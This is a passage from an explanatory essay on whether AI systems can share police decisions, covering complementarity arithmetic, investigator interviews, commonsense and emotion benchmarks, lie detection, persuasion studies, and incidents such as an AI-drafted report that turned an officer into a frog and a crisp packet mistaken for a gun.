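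Fixing software can still be hard, however. Google's photo software labelled some black people as gorillas in 2015, and three years later Google had apparently still not fixed the fault, but had only blocked the label. Someone also has to discover the error, which is especially hard when police forecast crime. If no burglary takes place on a street that the software picked out, either the patrol deterred the burglar or the forecast was wrong. Any other offences the patrol finds there enter the records and make the street look more dangerous in the next forecast.

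London's Metropolitan Police kept a database of alleged gang members, the Gang Matrix, which the Information Commissioner's Office criticised for labelling young black men as high-risk on the basis of flawed scoring. Karanasios notes that the force has since discontinued it. This partly supports the reply, since a force can't remove an officer's prejudice in the same way. But the people it wrongly labelled had already lived with the label. In August 2025 the British government announced a prototype for a national crime-prediction system, which it plans to deploy nationwide by 2030. An error that nobody finds before then could affect people all over the country, so the advantage of easy correction should be used before deployment.

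### Why different errors matter

People who favour sharing decisions hope that officers and machines can catch each other's mistakes and together do better than either would alone, a result called complementarity. Van Rooy (2024), in *Human–machine collaboration for enhanced decision-making in governance*, describes the strengths and weaknesses of each. Machines process large amounts of data quickly, but have difficulty with new and changing situations where information is incomplete. People bring experience and ethical considerations, but may cling to the first option they hear, look for confirmation of what they already believe, or give too much weight to a recent event. At the roadside, software could search thousands of records for the number plate while the officer smelled the driver's breath.

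Meehl himself gave the best-known example of what a person can add to a formula's prediction. A formula predicts that a professor will go to the cinema on Friday, as he does almost every week. Then somebody learns that he has just broken his leg. The formula does not take this fact into account, and anyone with common sense would overrule its prediction.

Even if an officer and a program have different strengths, combining their judgements may not improve decisions. Suppose each judges whether 100 drivers are fit to drive, and each gets 80 right. The officer accepts the answer when they agree, but has to choose between the two answers when they disagree.

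| Drivers both get wrong | Drivers they disagree about | Total right if she chooses correctly half the time | Total right if she chooses correctly three times in four | Total right if she always chooses correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| 10 | 20 | 80 | 85 | 90 |
| 4 | 32 | 80 | 88 | 96 |

In the top row, the officer and the program make exactly the same mistakes. They never disagree, so the program gives the officer no reason to look again and adds nothing. The bottom row shows what we should expect if their errors are independent, with both wrong in 20 per cent of 20 per cent of cases, or 4 per cent. Accuracy could then rise a lot, but only if the officer can tell which of them is right when they disagree. If she does no better than chance, accuracy stays at 80 per cent. If she is right in only one disagreement out of four, it falls to 64 + 8 = 72 per cent, which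 is worse than either of them alone.

Numerical estimates are easier to combine than yes-or-no decisions, because police can average two risk scores but must choose whether or not to arrest a driver. If two estimates of a risk are equally good, with error variance σ² and a correlation of ρ between their errors, their average has an error variance of σ²(1 + ρ)/2. Averaging therefore halves the variance when the errors are independent (ρ = 0) and leaves it unchanged when they are identical (ρ = 1).

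People who trust formulas doubt that officers will choose well between a formula's answer and their own. In 1989 Dawes, David Faust and Meehl argued that experts who are free to overrule a formula find too many exceptions. An officer who finds an exception in every other case would lose much of the formula's accuracy. The case for sharing the decision therefore depends on officers recognising real exceptions more often than they imagine false ones. Experiments with officers who receive AI advice provide some evidence on whether they do.

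Sharing also comes in degrees. Van Rooy uses a five-level scale, which is finer than the division into in, on and out of the loop. It separates a system that only offers options from one that picks an action for a person to approve, and a system that reports what it has done from one that informs nobody. Software that grades emergency calls could work at any of these levels. A dispatcher on the loop can complement the software only if she has time to step in and has information that the software lacks. Van Rooy suggests that a system that only offers options should present a varied range and explain them, so that people do not simply take the first one or the one they already liked.

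### What investigators want to keep

Research with people who do the work gives a more detailed picture of how they would divide it with AI. For *Towards User-Centred Design of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Law Enforcement*, Nowack, Alrajeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed twelve criminal investigators from three teams at a British agency about a tool the researchers were developing. The agency did not allow recordings, so the researchers took notes, and two of them independently extracted the investigators' requirements from the notes. After removing duplicates and anything outside the project, they had 827 requirements. Confidentiality rules prevented them from publishing the type of crime or what the tool does.

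The investigators had more data than they could process, and some of it was distressing to look at. They wanted help with both problems. One would rather have a slow tool than an inaccurate one, and defined accuracy as understanding context "like a human can", which is close to asking for common sense. Another wanted the tool to indicate when it was unsure. They gave people these tasks:

- assess information whose meaning the AI might miss
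- update the categories that the tool looks for when crime or government guidance changes
- check the results and fill in the finer details
- make a decision manually when they want to
- monitor the tool's performance over time, which Nowack and colleagues assign to data scientists.

Some investigators were also willing to explain their corrections so that the tool could learn from them. Explaining would take time, so the tool would at first save less work than its speed suggests.

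Nowack and colleagues conclude that full automation is very unlikely ever to happen in this field. Their interviews are good evidence of what help investigators would accept, but much weaker evidence of what future machines will be able to do. Twelve investigators at one agency are not a representative sample, and people may struggle to imagine their work being done without them. In *Designing Multi-Robot Ground Video Sensemaking with Public Safety Professionals* (2026), a study of software for searching video from ground robots, five of the nine users similarly valued help with narrowing a search, even when the results were imperfect, but wanted to make critical judgements themselves.

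### Using a tool without relying on it

People may not use a tool the way they say they would. Woodhams, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *How Analysts Use AI in High-Stakes Crime Linkage*, watched analysts at Britain's National Crime Agency use a tool called LATIS on real cases. The analysts search a database of around 37,000 cases for sexual offences by strangers that may share an offender. LATIS takes one offence and ranks others by the probability that the same person committed them. It also shows how much five features contributed to each score: similar behaviour, distance, time between the offences, time of day and the victims' ages. A separate chart, which uses no AI, shows the behaviours in each crime so that analysts can compare them.

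Six analysts completed 16 sessions while the researchers tracked their eyes and mouse clicks. In 12 sessions, the analyst opened the comparison chart at least ten times. But one analyst opened it only once in each of two sessions, for less than 20 seconds each time. The analysts looked most at the case reference number, which they used to find more information in other databases. They also noticed that another chart in the tool was showing incorrect data.

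Analysts paid most attention to distance and similar behaviour, which also contributed most to the tool's scores. Woodhams and colleagues take this as a sign that the tool displays what analysts need. But it also suggests that analysts and the tool may complement each other less, since an analyst who relies on the same evidence as the model is likely to make the same mistakes. The other databases offer a better check because they may contain information the model never used. The researchers studied how analysts used the tool, not whether it helped them identify more true links, so the study cannot show that analysts and the tool did better together than either did alone.

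Iannacci and Karanasios say that sharing a decision requires trusting and mistrusting a recommendation at the same time, as people do with witnesses every day. An officer can believe most of what the caller says about the drifting car and still check whether the driver is drunk. It is difficult to know when to check. An officer who mistrusts every recommendation equally gains nothing from the good ones, but one who checks only those that surprise her will miss the errors she shares with the machine. Iannacci and Karanasios base their advice on continuing research with English forces. In March 2026 they described this research as unpublished, and no published version seems to have appeared since, so other researchers cannot yet examine the evidence.

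### Missing persons

The search for a missing person is a promising case for sharing the decision, because police have to decide quickly how much effort to make and know very little at first. *Machine Learning-Based Method for Recommendation of Missing Person’s “Search Level”* proposes software to help police decide how large the search should be. In *Can harm be predicted?*, Sidebottom and Davies (2025) used records from two forces in England and Wales to develop and validate a statistical model for predicting which cases will end in harm.

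Few missing-person cases end in serious harm or death, which makes prediction difficult. In an invented example, 10 of 1,000 missing people will come to serious harm, and a model identifies 8 of them but also flags 10 per cent of the other 990. It flags 107 people in total (8 + 99), of whom only about one in thirteen is in serious danger. The list is much shorter than the original 1,000, but it leaves out two people who badly need help.

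An officer could improve on the list by learning something the model does not take into account, for example that a man left his insulin at home. This is a real broken leg, and she should go out looking for him even if his score is low. But she will learn it only if she asks his family, and she may see a low score and decide she needn't ask. She could also talk herself out of searching for one of the eight because he has run away before and always come back. How often each of these things happens determines whether the officer and the model together find more people in time than either would alone.

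### Where the three positions part

Some people would keep these decisions with officers, some would give more of them to machines, and some would have officers and machines share them. These groups disagree on four questions.

1. What can current systems do? Supporters of machines can accept that these systems lack all three disputed abilities, as Burgess's points did, if the systems still do better on a particular task.
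2. How good is officers' intuition? If it is poor, keeping a decision with an officer protects nobody. If it is good but officers apply it inconsistently, a formula might help them without replacing them.
3. Does a human check correct the machine? Sharing depends on this more than the other positions do. It fails if officers accept the machine's mistakes and overrule its correct answers.
4. Which decisions must a person make however good the machine becomes? A supporter of machines may say none, provided that the results are fair and accurate. Someone who disagrees might say that a man who loses his liberty is owed a decision by a person who can answer for it, even if a machine would have reached the same one. Better predictions cannot settle that disagreement.

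## Do current systems have common sense?

Officers need common sense most when no procedure fits what they have found. *A Values-based Methodology in Policing* (Paulsen, 2019) explains that this happens often because many police tasks are not well defined, and a routine one can become confusing without warning. Police have step-by-step cards for only some common situations. The sociologist Egon Bittner described the job as dealing with things that should not be happening and cannot wait.

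Experienced officers also draw on tacit knowledge, know-how they cannot fully put into words. For example, they learn what their area normally looks like and notice when something is out of place. Where neither experience nor research covers a situation, officers often rely on common sense, which Paulsen describes as looking for the most probable explanation when the facts are uncertain. But people find it hard to control their biases when they reason this way, and a solution that seems to suit everyone can feel justified without further thought.

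His example is close to the drifting car. An officer stops a man of about 40 who is driving unsteadily. The man says the car is his brother's, he hasn't driven a manual for ten years, and his foot slipped on the clutch. He has no licence to show, and says someone stole his wallet at the train station yesterday and he is on his way to report the theft. The officer believes him and decides to help. When she reviews the case later, she concludes that she should have checked who he was, perhaps by phoning the brother, and escorted him to the police station.

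Judging the man's story takes physical, social and situational knowledge. Physical knowledge covers how objects and bodies behave, such as what a car does when a foot slips off the clutch. Social knowledge covers what people want and are likely to do. A man who has lost his wallet would probably go to the police, but a car thief might invent the same story. Situational knowledge covers what kind of situation this is and what is normal in it. It would be normal for a man to drive his brother's car on a summer visit, but unusual for him to drive it at three in the morning with a broken side window.

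### Tests of everyday knowledge

Early tests of common sense asked machines to work out what a pronoun referred to. In "The councillors refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence", "they" means the councillors. If "feared" becomes "advocated", "they" means the demonstrators, although the grammar is the same. The computer scientist Terry Winograd published the original of this example in 1972, and in 2011 Hector Levesque proposed a test made up of such pairs, called Winograd schemas. He expected machines to need everyday knowledge to get them right. By 2019 language models were getting about 90 per cent right. According to *BrainBench* (2026), a paper that introduces a newer set of questions, the best models now also come close to people on most later tests, which raises the question of whether the tests measure reasoning or pattern-matching.

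A fixed list of right answers also hides people's disagreement about what is common sense. In *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*, Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2025) measured how far people treat each of many statements as common sense, and scored individual people and language models side by side. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores don't show how models perform in late 2026. But the method suits policing well, because two good officers can disagree about what is normal on a street.

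Other researchers write questions that ordinary people find easy and models find hard. The best-known test of this kind is SimpleBench. In one of its published questions, someone drops ice cubes into a hot frying pan over several minutes, and the model has to say how many whole cubes are left at the end. The answer is none, because the ice has melted, but the question includes numbers that a model might add up. Epoch AI's *SimpleBench*, a page from a research institute that tracks AI progress, says the test has 213 multiple-choice questions about space, time and social cues, each with six options. Some are trick questions. Each model answers every question five times, and its score is the average.

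On SimpleBench, where guessing would give about 17 per cent, the August 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 17.8 per cent. The best model that autumn, OpenAI's o1-preview, scored 41.7 per cent, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview reached 76.4 per cent in late 2025. SimpleBench's *Where Everyday Human Reasoning Still Surpasses Frontier Models* gives 81.9 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Fable and 83.7 per cent for people. That title may already be out of date, because Tabbit's *SimpleBench* (2026), a blog post from a browser company, lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 86.6 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Pro at 86.5 per cent in early September. Tabbit marks its figures as unverified, but its scores for people and the earlier Fable match those on SimpleBench's own page.

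The human score is too rough to show whether the best models have overtaken people. It comes from nine people who, according to Tabbit, answered 25 questions each. Even if we treat their 225 answers as independent, the margin of error is about 5 percentage points either way (1.96 × √(0.837 × 0.163 ÷ 225) ≈ 0.048). Both 81.9 and 86.6 per cent are within that margin of the human score of 83.7 per cent. The best models are about level with ordinary people on this test, whereas the best one in autumn 2024 got fewer than half the questions right.

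The test is also easier than real life in one respect. Every model receives a standard instruction to pick the most realistic answer, which is a strong hint, and that answer is always among the six options. An officer trying to work out why a driver is silent has to think of the possible explanations without such a list.

### The car wash

Early in 2026 many people noticed that language models struggled with a much simpler question. Someone wants to wash a car, and the car wash is 100 metres away. Should they walk or drive? They should drive, because the car has to be there. *BrainBench* reports that Opper AI, a software company, put a version of the question to 53 models and most recommended walking.

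Jo (2026) investigated why in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*. He asked one model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, the question 20 times under each of six conditions. Some conditions included the STAR method, which makes the model write out the situation, task, action and result before it answers.

| What the model received with the question | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% |
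| A role to play | 0% |
| Details about the user, including the car and where it was parked | 30% |
| The STAR method | 85% |
| The STAR method and the details | 95% |
| All of these together | 100% |

Giving the model more facts about the car helped much less than making it state the goal. So the model probably already had all the information it needed about car washes, but didn't use it until it had to write down what the trip was for.

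The improvement was fragile. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) describes a follow-up with the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6. With STAR alone, the model was right in all 100 trials. When STAR was part of a longer set of instructions, like those companies build into products, the model was right in none of 20 trials with one version and 6 of 20 with another. A police force would buy a product of that kind, with pages of instructions about law, policy and format, so a good result from a short prompt is weak evidence of how the product would perform.

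Each of these two studies tested one model on one question. The car wash question is also famous by now, so a new model may answer it correctly only because developers have trained it on that question. A larger study, *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026), introduces SaliTrap, a set of 1,145 requests that cannot work as stated. In some, the tool is wrong for the job, such as a slotted spoon for carrying water. Others have the wrong surroundings (a lighter 50 metres under the sea), the wrong order of events (buying umbrellas to prevent yesterday's rain) or a substitute that the rules don't allow (paying with a photograph of banknotes). Each request also contains numbers that invite a calculation. A model passes only if it identifies the problem and declines to plan around it.

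Claude Opus 4.7 did best of the 12 models, with 54.8 per cent, and eight scored below 30 per cent. The scores are low partly because Wu and colleagues tried their questions on a strong model, kept the ones it failed and hid the traps better in the ones it saw through. They say the set is meant to expose weaknesses, not to estimate how often models fail in everyday use. Their main results include no score for people, some of whom would surely miss the better-hidden traps too.

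How the models failed is more informative than how often. GLM-5.1, a Chinese model, mentioned the problem but went ahead in 44 per cent of its answers, and mentioned it and refused in only 27 per cent. The models failed more often when requests contained more numbers. When Wu and colleagues asked about the same facts separately from the task, the models could often supply the fact they had ignored, and a short extra instruction closed much of the gap. Newer versions also did better. Claude Opus rose from 44.5 to 54.8 per cent between versions 4.6 and 4.7, and GPT rose from 41.2 to 45.5 per cent between 5.4 and 5.5. GPT-6 Astra came out after the study.

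An officer could easily set this kind of trap by accident. Suppose she tells an AI assistant that a driver two metres away has ignored two orders, 40 seconds apart, and asks how much longer she should wait before forcing the door. The wording of her question could lead the assistant to answer with a number of seconds, but a sensible reply would first ask whether the driver can hear her.

### How quickly "cannot" goes out of date

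Questions about car washes and frying pans test knowledge that a model could have picked up from text. ARC-AGI-3, a test from the ARC Prize Foundation, relies on such knowledge as little as possible. It consists of small games without instructions. Players have to work out the controls and the goal by experimenting, and they score higher if they use fewer actions. People can solve all of the games.

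When the foundation released the test in March 2026, the best score by any leading model was about 0.5 per cent. In September it scored GPT-6 Astra at 62.7 per cent on the same standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games. The claim that AI could not work out an unfamiliar game, which was correct in March, was therefore out of date within six months. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 99.9 per cent, but on a different harness, with features OpenAI designed to manage what the model keeps in its working memory, so 62.7 per cent is the fairer comparison with March. The foundation also adjusted its scoring after release. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that in at least one level an unlucky early choice could rule out the best score, however well someone played afterwards. Such changes might account for a little of the rise, but hardly for most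 of it.

This is good evidence about the speed of progress but poor evidence about police work. The rules of a game stay the same while the player works them out, whereas a driver can change his mind because of what the officer just did. A wrong move in a game loses a few points, but a driver may not survive an officer's wrong move. The games also show everything relevant on a small, clean screen. They leave out everyday knowledge on purpose, so a perfect score would show that a system learns quickly, but not that it knows everyday things such as what a hearing aid is for.

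AI has made less progress in physical work than in games. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, finds that robots still struggle in unstructured environments. Its main exception is self-driving cars, which now operate on a large scale and have promising early safety records. They are relevant here because people used to say that city driving took common sense too. But a self-driving car can usually slow down or stop when it doesn't understand a situation, whereas people often call an officer because a situation is hard to understand.

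### The officer who turned into a frog

In December 2025 FOX 13 News' *How Utah police departments are using AI to keep streets safer* described a draft police report from Heber City, Utah, in which an officer had turned into a frog. An AI program had written the draft from a body camera recording. Sergeant Rick Keel explained that the software had picked up *The Princess and the Frog*, a Disney film playing in the background. Axios repeated the story in *How AI turned a Utah police officer into a frog* (2026), as did other outlets.

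The location of the incident is less certain than they suggest. The Park Record's *Heber City Police Department test-pilots AI software* (2025) reports that the city's police chief, Parker Sever, told the council a very similar story in late October, before his department began its trial. In his version, the report came from the police in West Jordan, where his son-in-law works, and the film was something like *Harry Potter*. There may have been two such drafts, or the same story may have spread from one department to the other. Techdirt's *Report Says AI That Hallucinated A Cop Into A Frog* attributes the error to a program called Draft One, but Heber City was testing two programs, and FOX 13 News does not identify which one was responsible. Keel and Sever agree that the cause was sound from a screen in the room.

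The main fault was a lack of context rather than perception. The film's dialogue really was on the recording, but the program treated voices from a television as part of the incident. Draft One works from sound alone, while Code Four, the other program on trial, also uses the picture and so is more likely to detect the television. But the claim that an officer became a frog is doubtful even without a picture. Any current language model would probably call it doubtful if asked directly, so this looks like the failure that Wu and colleagues found, in which a model has the relevant knowledge but does not apply it to the task.

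The people who reviewed the draft caught the mistake easily because it was absurd. Dialogue from a crime drama would have been more dangerous. If a character had said he had a knife, the draft might have attributed the knife to a real suspect, and a tired officer could have missed the error.

Another Heber City sergeant, Josh Weishar, found the drafts more detailed than his own reports, because an officer tends to remember only the key facts. The extra detail helps when the officer forgets something important. But picking out the key facts takes common sense, and the frog appeared in a draft because the program failed to leave out something irrelevant. David Ferguson, who directs Utah's association of criminal defence lawyers, objects to prosecuting people on "whatever a software determines is relevant" in the footage.

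Heber City kept using AI to write reports. In KPCW's *Heber City police using AI for live translation, report writing* (2026), Sever says a report that could take an hour now takes about ten minutes, and that the drafts he has seen are better than what officers wrote before. He may well be right about the prose, but someone reading a finished report could not tell whether a plausible sentence had come from a television.

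### The crisp packet

The other case put a 16-year-old boy, Taki Allen, in danger. On the evening of 20 October 2025, he was outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, with friends from football practice. He had just finished a packet of crisps and put it in his pocket. According to his account in The Baltimore Banner, police arrived minutes later, pointed guns at him, handcuffed him and searched him. Body camera footage described by WMAR-2 News also shows the handcuffing and the search. Omnilert, a system that checks the school's cameras for guns, had raised an alert about him.

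The timeline in Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) is brief:

- 7.04 pm: Omnilert sends the alert.
- 7.05 to 7.06 pm: safety staff look at the image and cancel the alert.
- 7.17 pm: the principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local station.
- 7.23 pm: the first officer arrives, looking for a suspicious person with a weapon.

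This began as a failure of perception, though accounts differ on what the software got wrong. A company spokesperson said that the lighting and other problems with the image made the packet look like a gun. Maryland's Inspector General for Education found that the software reacted to the movement, position and angle of Allen's hand rather than to the packet. The hand held an unidentified object near his hip. The software misjudged an object that was there, whereas Copilot invented a football match for West Midlands Police.

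Context might have corrected the mistake. Anyone who knows schools expects hungry teenagers to sit around outside after practice, but according to the inspector general, the software analyzes only the moving object. Context alone isn't enough, though, because a boy at a school may really have a gun. ArcaMax notes that an Omnilert system failed to detect the weapon in a shooting at Antioch High School in Nashville in January 2025.

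The failure that brought armed police to the school came after the safety staff had checked the alert and reached the right answer, which took them less than two minutes. The principal had opened the alert on a phone and zoomed in on the picture, and noticed the cancellation only after police had cleared the grounds. The Baltimore Banner also reports that the district had received thousands of Omnilert alerts since 2023 and that fewer than 1 per cent required a call to the police. A system with that record depends on people to supply the common sense it lacks, so their decision has to reach everyone who received the alert, which in this case was fifteen people.

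### What this means for the silent driver

A leading model would probably suggest low blood sugar if given a written account of the roadside scene, so the premise that present AI lacks common sense is too strong for cases like this. More accurately, current models have a great deal of knowledge about everyday life but apply it unreliably, especially when a request includes distracting details or long instructions.

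Most of the evidence for what current systems know concerns physical and social knowledge, and nearly all of it is in writing. Both police failures fell outside that evidence. The report program had to tell an incident from a film, and Omnilert had to recognise an object in poor light and would have needed to know what people normally do on that spot. A machine beside the car would face all of these problems at once. Its camera might mistake the driver's glucose meter for a phone, or its microphone might pick up an argument on his radio. If, as some claim, nobody can model relevance, such mistakes should persist. The scores since 2024 make that risky to assume, but written questions can't show that the mistakes will stop.

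This supports some uses much better than others. A program that reads the dispatcher's notes and reminds an officer that the driver may be ill or deaf can help even if it is right only occasionally, because a wrong reminder takes just a few seconds of her time, as long as it doesn't happen at every stop. But a program that classifies the driver as defiant and unlocks the next level of force has to be right nearly every time, in situations that no published test resembles.

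### A test that could settle it

Police could test how much common sense these systems have on the job by using real incidents. Researchers would choose body camera recordings at random from ordinary shifts, including the many stops where nothing happened. They would pause each recording just before an officer had to decide something, then ask both the system and a group of experienced officers what was going on, what they still needed to find out and what they would do next, without giving them options to choose from. The system would run with the same long instructions as the product police would buy, and researchers would keep the recordings private so that developers could not train on them.

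Some answers would be easy to mark, because a hospital record or a breath test later showed what was wrong with the driver. Other officers could mark the rest without knowing which came from a machine. Where the experienced officers disagreed with one another, researchers could compare the system with the whole range of human answers, as Nguyen and colleagues did.

The test would have to be large, because the cases that matter most are rare. If one stop in 200 involved a driver who seemed drunk but was ill, ten thousand recordings would contain about 50 such drivers. If the officers recognised 40 of them and the system 45, the difference could easily be due to chance. Testers would also need to count serious mistakes separately, since a system could do better on average and still send armed police to more people who were only holding crisps.

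Recordings are also limited because nobody can intervene in them, for example by tapping on the driver's window. Researchers could partly get round this by running the system during live incidents, hiding its output from the officers, and recording its interpretation before anyone knew the outcome. To test what it would do next and how the driver would respond, they would need trained actors in a parked car. No police force appears to have published a test like this.

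## Can current systems read and answer emotion?

If the silent driver is too frightened to move, the officer has to see that he is afraid, understand why, and say or do something that calms him. Machines are better at some of these tasks than others. Language models can explain what a person in a written story probably feels, and readers often like the models' replies to people in distress. The science behind software that infers feelings from a face or voice is much weaker. The published tests provide little evidence about whether a machine can calm someone in danger.

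### Faces and voices

Developers usually train emotion recognition software on thousands of photographs or recordings. People label each one "angry", "afraid" and so on, and training adjusts the software until its answers match the labels. The software then produces a probability for each label when it is given a new face. Some programs also measure which facial muscles have moved. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* describes one that scores 36 features of the face and head, including a hand over the face.

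Labels are the weak point of software that reads emotion from faces, because someone who labels a photograph "afraid" records how the face looks to her and usually can't know what the person felt. Software that matches her labels every time will also repeat her mistakes about what people felt.

In *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019), the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and four colleagues reviewed research on how reliably facial movements reveal emotion. For a scowl to reveal anger, people would have to scowl most of the time when they are angry and rarely when they are not, across situations and cultures. The reviewers concluded that facial movements do not meet these conditions. Barrett has said that people scowl less than 30 per cent of the time when they are angry.

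Suppose police stop 1,000 drivers, 100 of them are angry, and 30 of those scowl. Suppose one in ten of the other 900 also scowls, perhaps because of the sun. A camera that detected scowls perfectly would pick out 120 drivers, 90 of whom were not angry, so better scowl detection would not solve the problem.

Other studies mostly support the reviewers. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* analysed photographs of actors responding to detailed scenarios. The actors portrayed only fear, happiness and surprise, out of 13 categories of emotion, with even moderate consistency. Viewers also judged the photographs differently when they knew the scenario. *Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers*, which reports two studies in northern Tanzania, found little evidence that people everywhere see the same emotions in the same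 faces.

Other evidence shows that faces do carry some information about feelings. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* used 45,231 videos of people's reactions in North America, Europe and Japan to identify 12 dimensions of facial expression that distinguish one emotional experience from another. But a link found across tens of thousands of videos can still be too weak for an officer to act on with a single driver.

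General-purpose models can now label the emotions on faces without special training. Nelson and colleagues (2025, *npj Digital Medicine*) showed GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet photographs of actors posing emotions. GPT-4o and Gemini did as well as people or better, especially on calm and surprised faces, but all three models often misidentified fear, the emotion that matters most beside the car. Newer models may well have improved, but a high score on posed faces mainly shows that a model has learned what people think fear looks like.

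An average can also hide differences between groups. In 2018 Lauren Rhue ran photographs of professional basketball players through two commercial programs, which assigned more negative emotions to black players than to white players. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (Sharma, 2024) cites work that also found gaps between age groups. These results are too old to show how 2026 models perform, but they are a good reason for a police force to ask for separate error rates for each emotion and each group, measured on real people in bad light, before it buys a system.

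### Invalid in practice or in principle?

Police have long identified people by physical features such as fingerprints. Podoletz (2022), in *We have to talk about emotional AI and crime*, distinguishes this from attempts to find criminality in the body, which Cesare Lombroso made famous in the nineteenth century and which never produced reliable evidence. She places emotion recognition closer to Lombroso's project, although he used fixed features and the software uses behaviour that changes from moment to moment. She argues that police should not use it in public spaces, because the evidence that it works is very weak and because it would let them infer people's intentions as well as watch what they do. She would still question it even if it became accurate.

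Inferring intention from feeling is risky even when the software identifies the feeling correctly. A man may look frightened because he has drugs in the boot or because an officer hurt him the last time police stopped him, and his face looks the same in both cases.

Sharma discusses a broader objection, that some systems are "Impossible AI", meaning they are built for tasks no AI could perform. Critics put emotion recognition in this category, along with software that is supposed to detect criminality. One company, Faception, claims it can tell from a photograph whether someone is a terrorist. Sharma does not take a position on which systems belong in the category.

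Whether emotion recognition is possible depends on how one describes the task. If Barrett and her colleagues are right, nobody can reliably read anger from a face alone, because the face often doesn't show it. But people do sometimes work out what a stranger feels from his face, his words and the situation together, so that task can't be impossible in principle. A machine would need common sense to do it, for example to know that a man smiling beside a wrecked car is probably not happy.

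### Machines that claim to detect lies

Lie detection adds another uncertain step, from what a person feels to whether he is telling the truth. The best-known European attempt was iBorderCtrl, a research project the European Union funded from 2016 to 2019. An animated border guard on a screen questioned travellers while software looked for tiny facial movements that supposedly indicated lying. In an early test on 32 people, the system was right about three times in four. When a journalist from *The Intercept* tried it in 2019 and answered honestly, it classed 4 of her 16 answers as false.

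Language models have not solved the problem. In *The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments*, Markowitz and Levine (2025) had AI judge recordings of people who were lying or telling the truth. In an interrogation setting, the AI caught about 86 per cent of the lies but recognised only about 20 per cent of the truths. With equal numbers of lies and truths, its accuracy would be 53 per cent, hardly better than tossing a coin. Police who looked only at the first figure might think the AI was good at detecting lies, when it was judging most people to be lying whether or not they were.

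People, including police officers, are not very good at this either. More training data from police files would not obviously help, because a file often records only that an officer thought someone was lying, and software trained on it would learn to repeat officers' suspicions. A more promising use of AI is to check what a person says against other evidence, as the officer in Paulsen's example could have done by phoning the driver's brother.

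### Understanding feelings on paper

Machines do much better when somebody describes the situation in words. *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests* (Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro, 2025) reports that six models, including ChatGPT-4 and DeepSeek V3, averaged 81 per cent on five standard tests, against 56 per cent for the people who took the tests in the original validation studies. *Large language models can outperform humans in social situational judgments* (Mittelstädt, Maier and colleagues, 2024) had already reported that models could outperform people on similar questions about social situations.

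Questions of this kind describe a person in difficulty and ask what he feels or what would help him most. A police version might describe a driver who has just learned of his mother's death and ask whether the officer should repeat her order, offer him a moment, or tell him that everyone loses a parent. These tests, like others, may have been in the models' training data, but memory can't fully explain the results. Schlegel and colleagues also had ChatGPT-4 write new questions for each test, then gave its versions and the originals to 467 people. A system that can write usable questions about emotion must have learned a good deal about how people describe it.

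The claim that AI lacks all emotional understanding is therefore out of date, at least for written cases. But the tests describe the man in the car in writing, so they don't measure whether a system could gather those facts itself. When a question mentions his mother, for example, it already supplies the most important fact, which someone would have had to find out.

### Replies that people prefer

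Knowing what a person feels does not guarantee a good reply. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) reports four experiments with 556 participants, who read short accounts of good and bad personal experiences and compared replies from AI with replies from people. Participants rated the AI replies as more compassionate and preferred them, even when the human replies came from trained crisis responders and when participants knew which replies came from AI.

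That is strong evidence that AI can write compassionate-sounding text, but weaker evidence that the text comforts anyone, because the raters were not the people in trouble. A calm reader can admire three warm, well-ordered paragraphs that a panicking person would not finish. Crisis responders also have to keep someone talking, notice when he stops, and get help to him, and a single written reply can't show whether AI can do these things.

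*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports the most demanding experiments of the three, which used live exchanges. The researchers collected 18,978 text conversations from 6,923 people. In three of their four studies, participants rated their agreement with a British policy on a scale from 0 to 100, chatted with an AI or a human persuader for a median of 14 minutes, then rated it again. Nobody told them which kind of partner they had. The human persuaders had cash incentives, and the debaters among them chose the issues and spent about eight paid hours preparing.

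| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in attitudes (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

In the remaining study, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence compared with a chat about something unrelated, while talking to a professional canvasser raised it by about 7 pence. Participants also rated the AI as more empathetic than the canvassers.

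The reason for the AI's success suggests that it could not talk the silent driver out of his car. The AI wrote 294 words per message in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted persuasion very well, and the unrestricted AI made about 37, compared with 12 for the restricted one. A frightened man cannot take in 37 claims, and an officer who wants to calm him will probably say very little.

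Still, the restricted AI tied with some of the best debaters in the world, which few officers could do. We also can't assume that a human presence would restore people's advantage. Hackenburg and colleagues cite recent studies in which video persuaded people only slightly better than text, and adding high-quality listening to a video conversation made no difference.

Political chats differ from roadside stops in other ways. Participants risked little and could end the conversation after two exchanges, but the driver cannot leave and may think that the officer is about to shoot him. Her authority over him can make an ordinary sentence sound like a threat. She can also step back, lower her torch or crouch to his level, which may calm him more than anything she says. Even if she persuades him that he ought to get out, he may still be too scared to move.

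### How Bobbi handles distress

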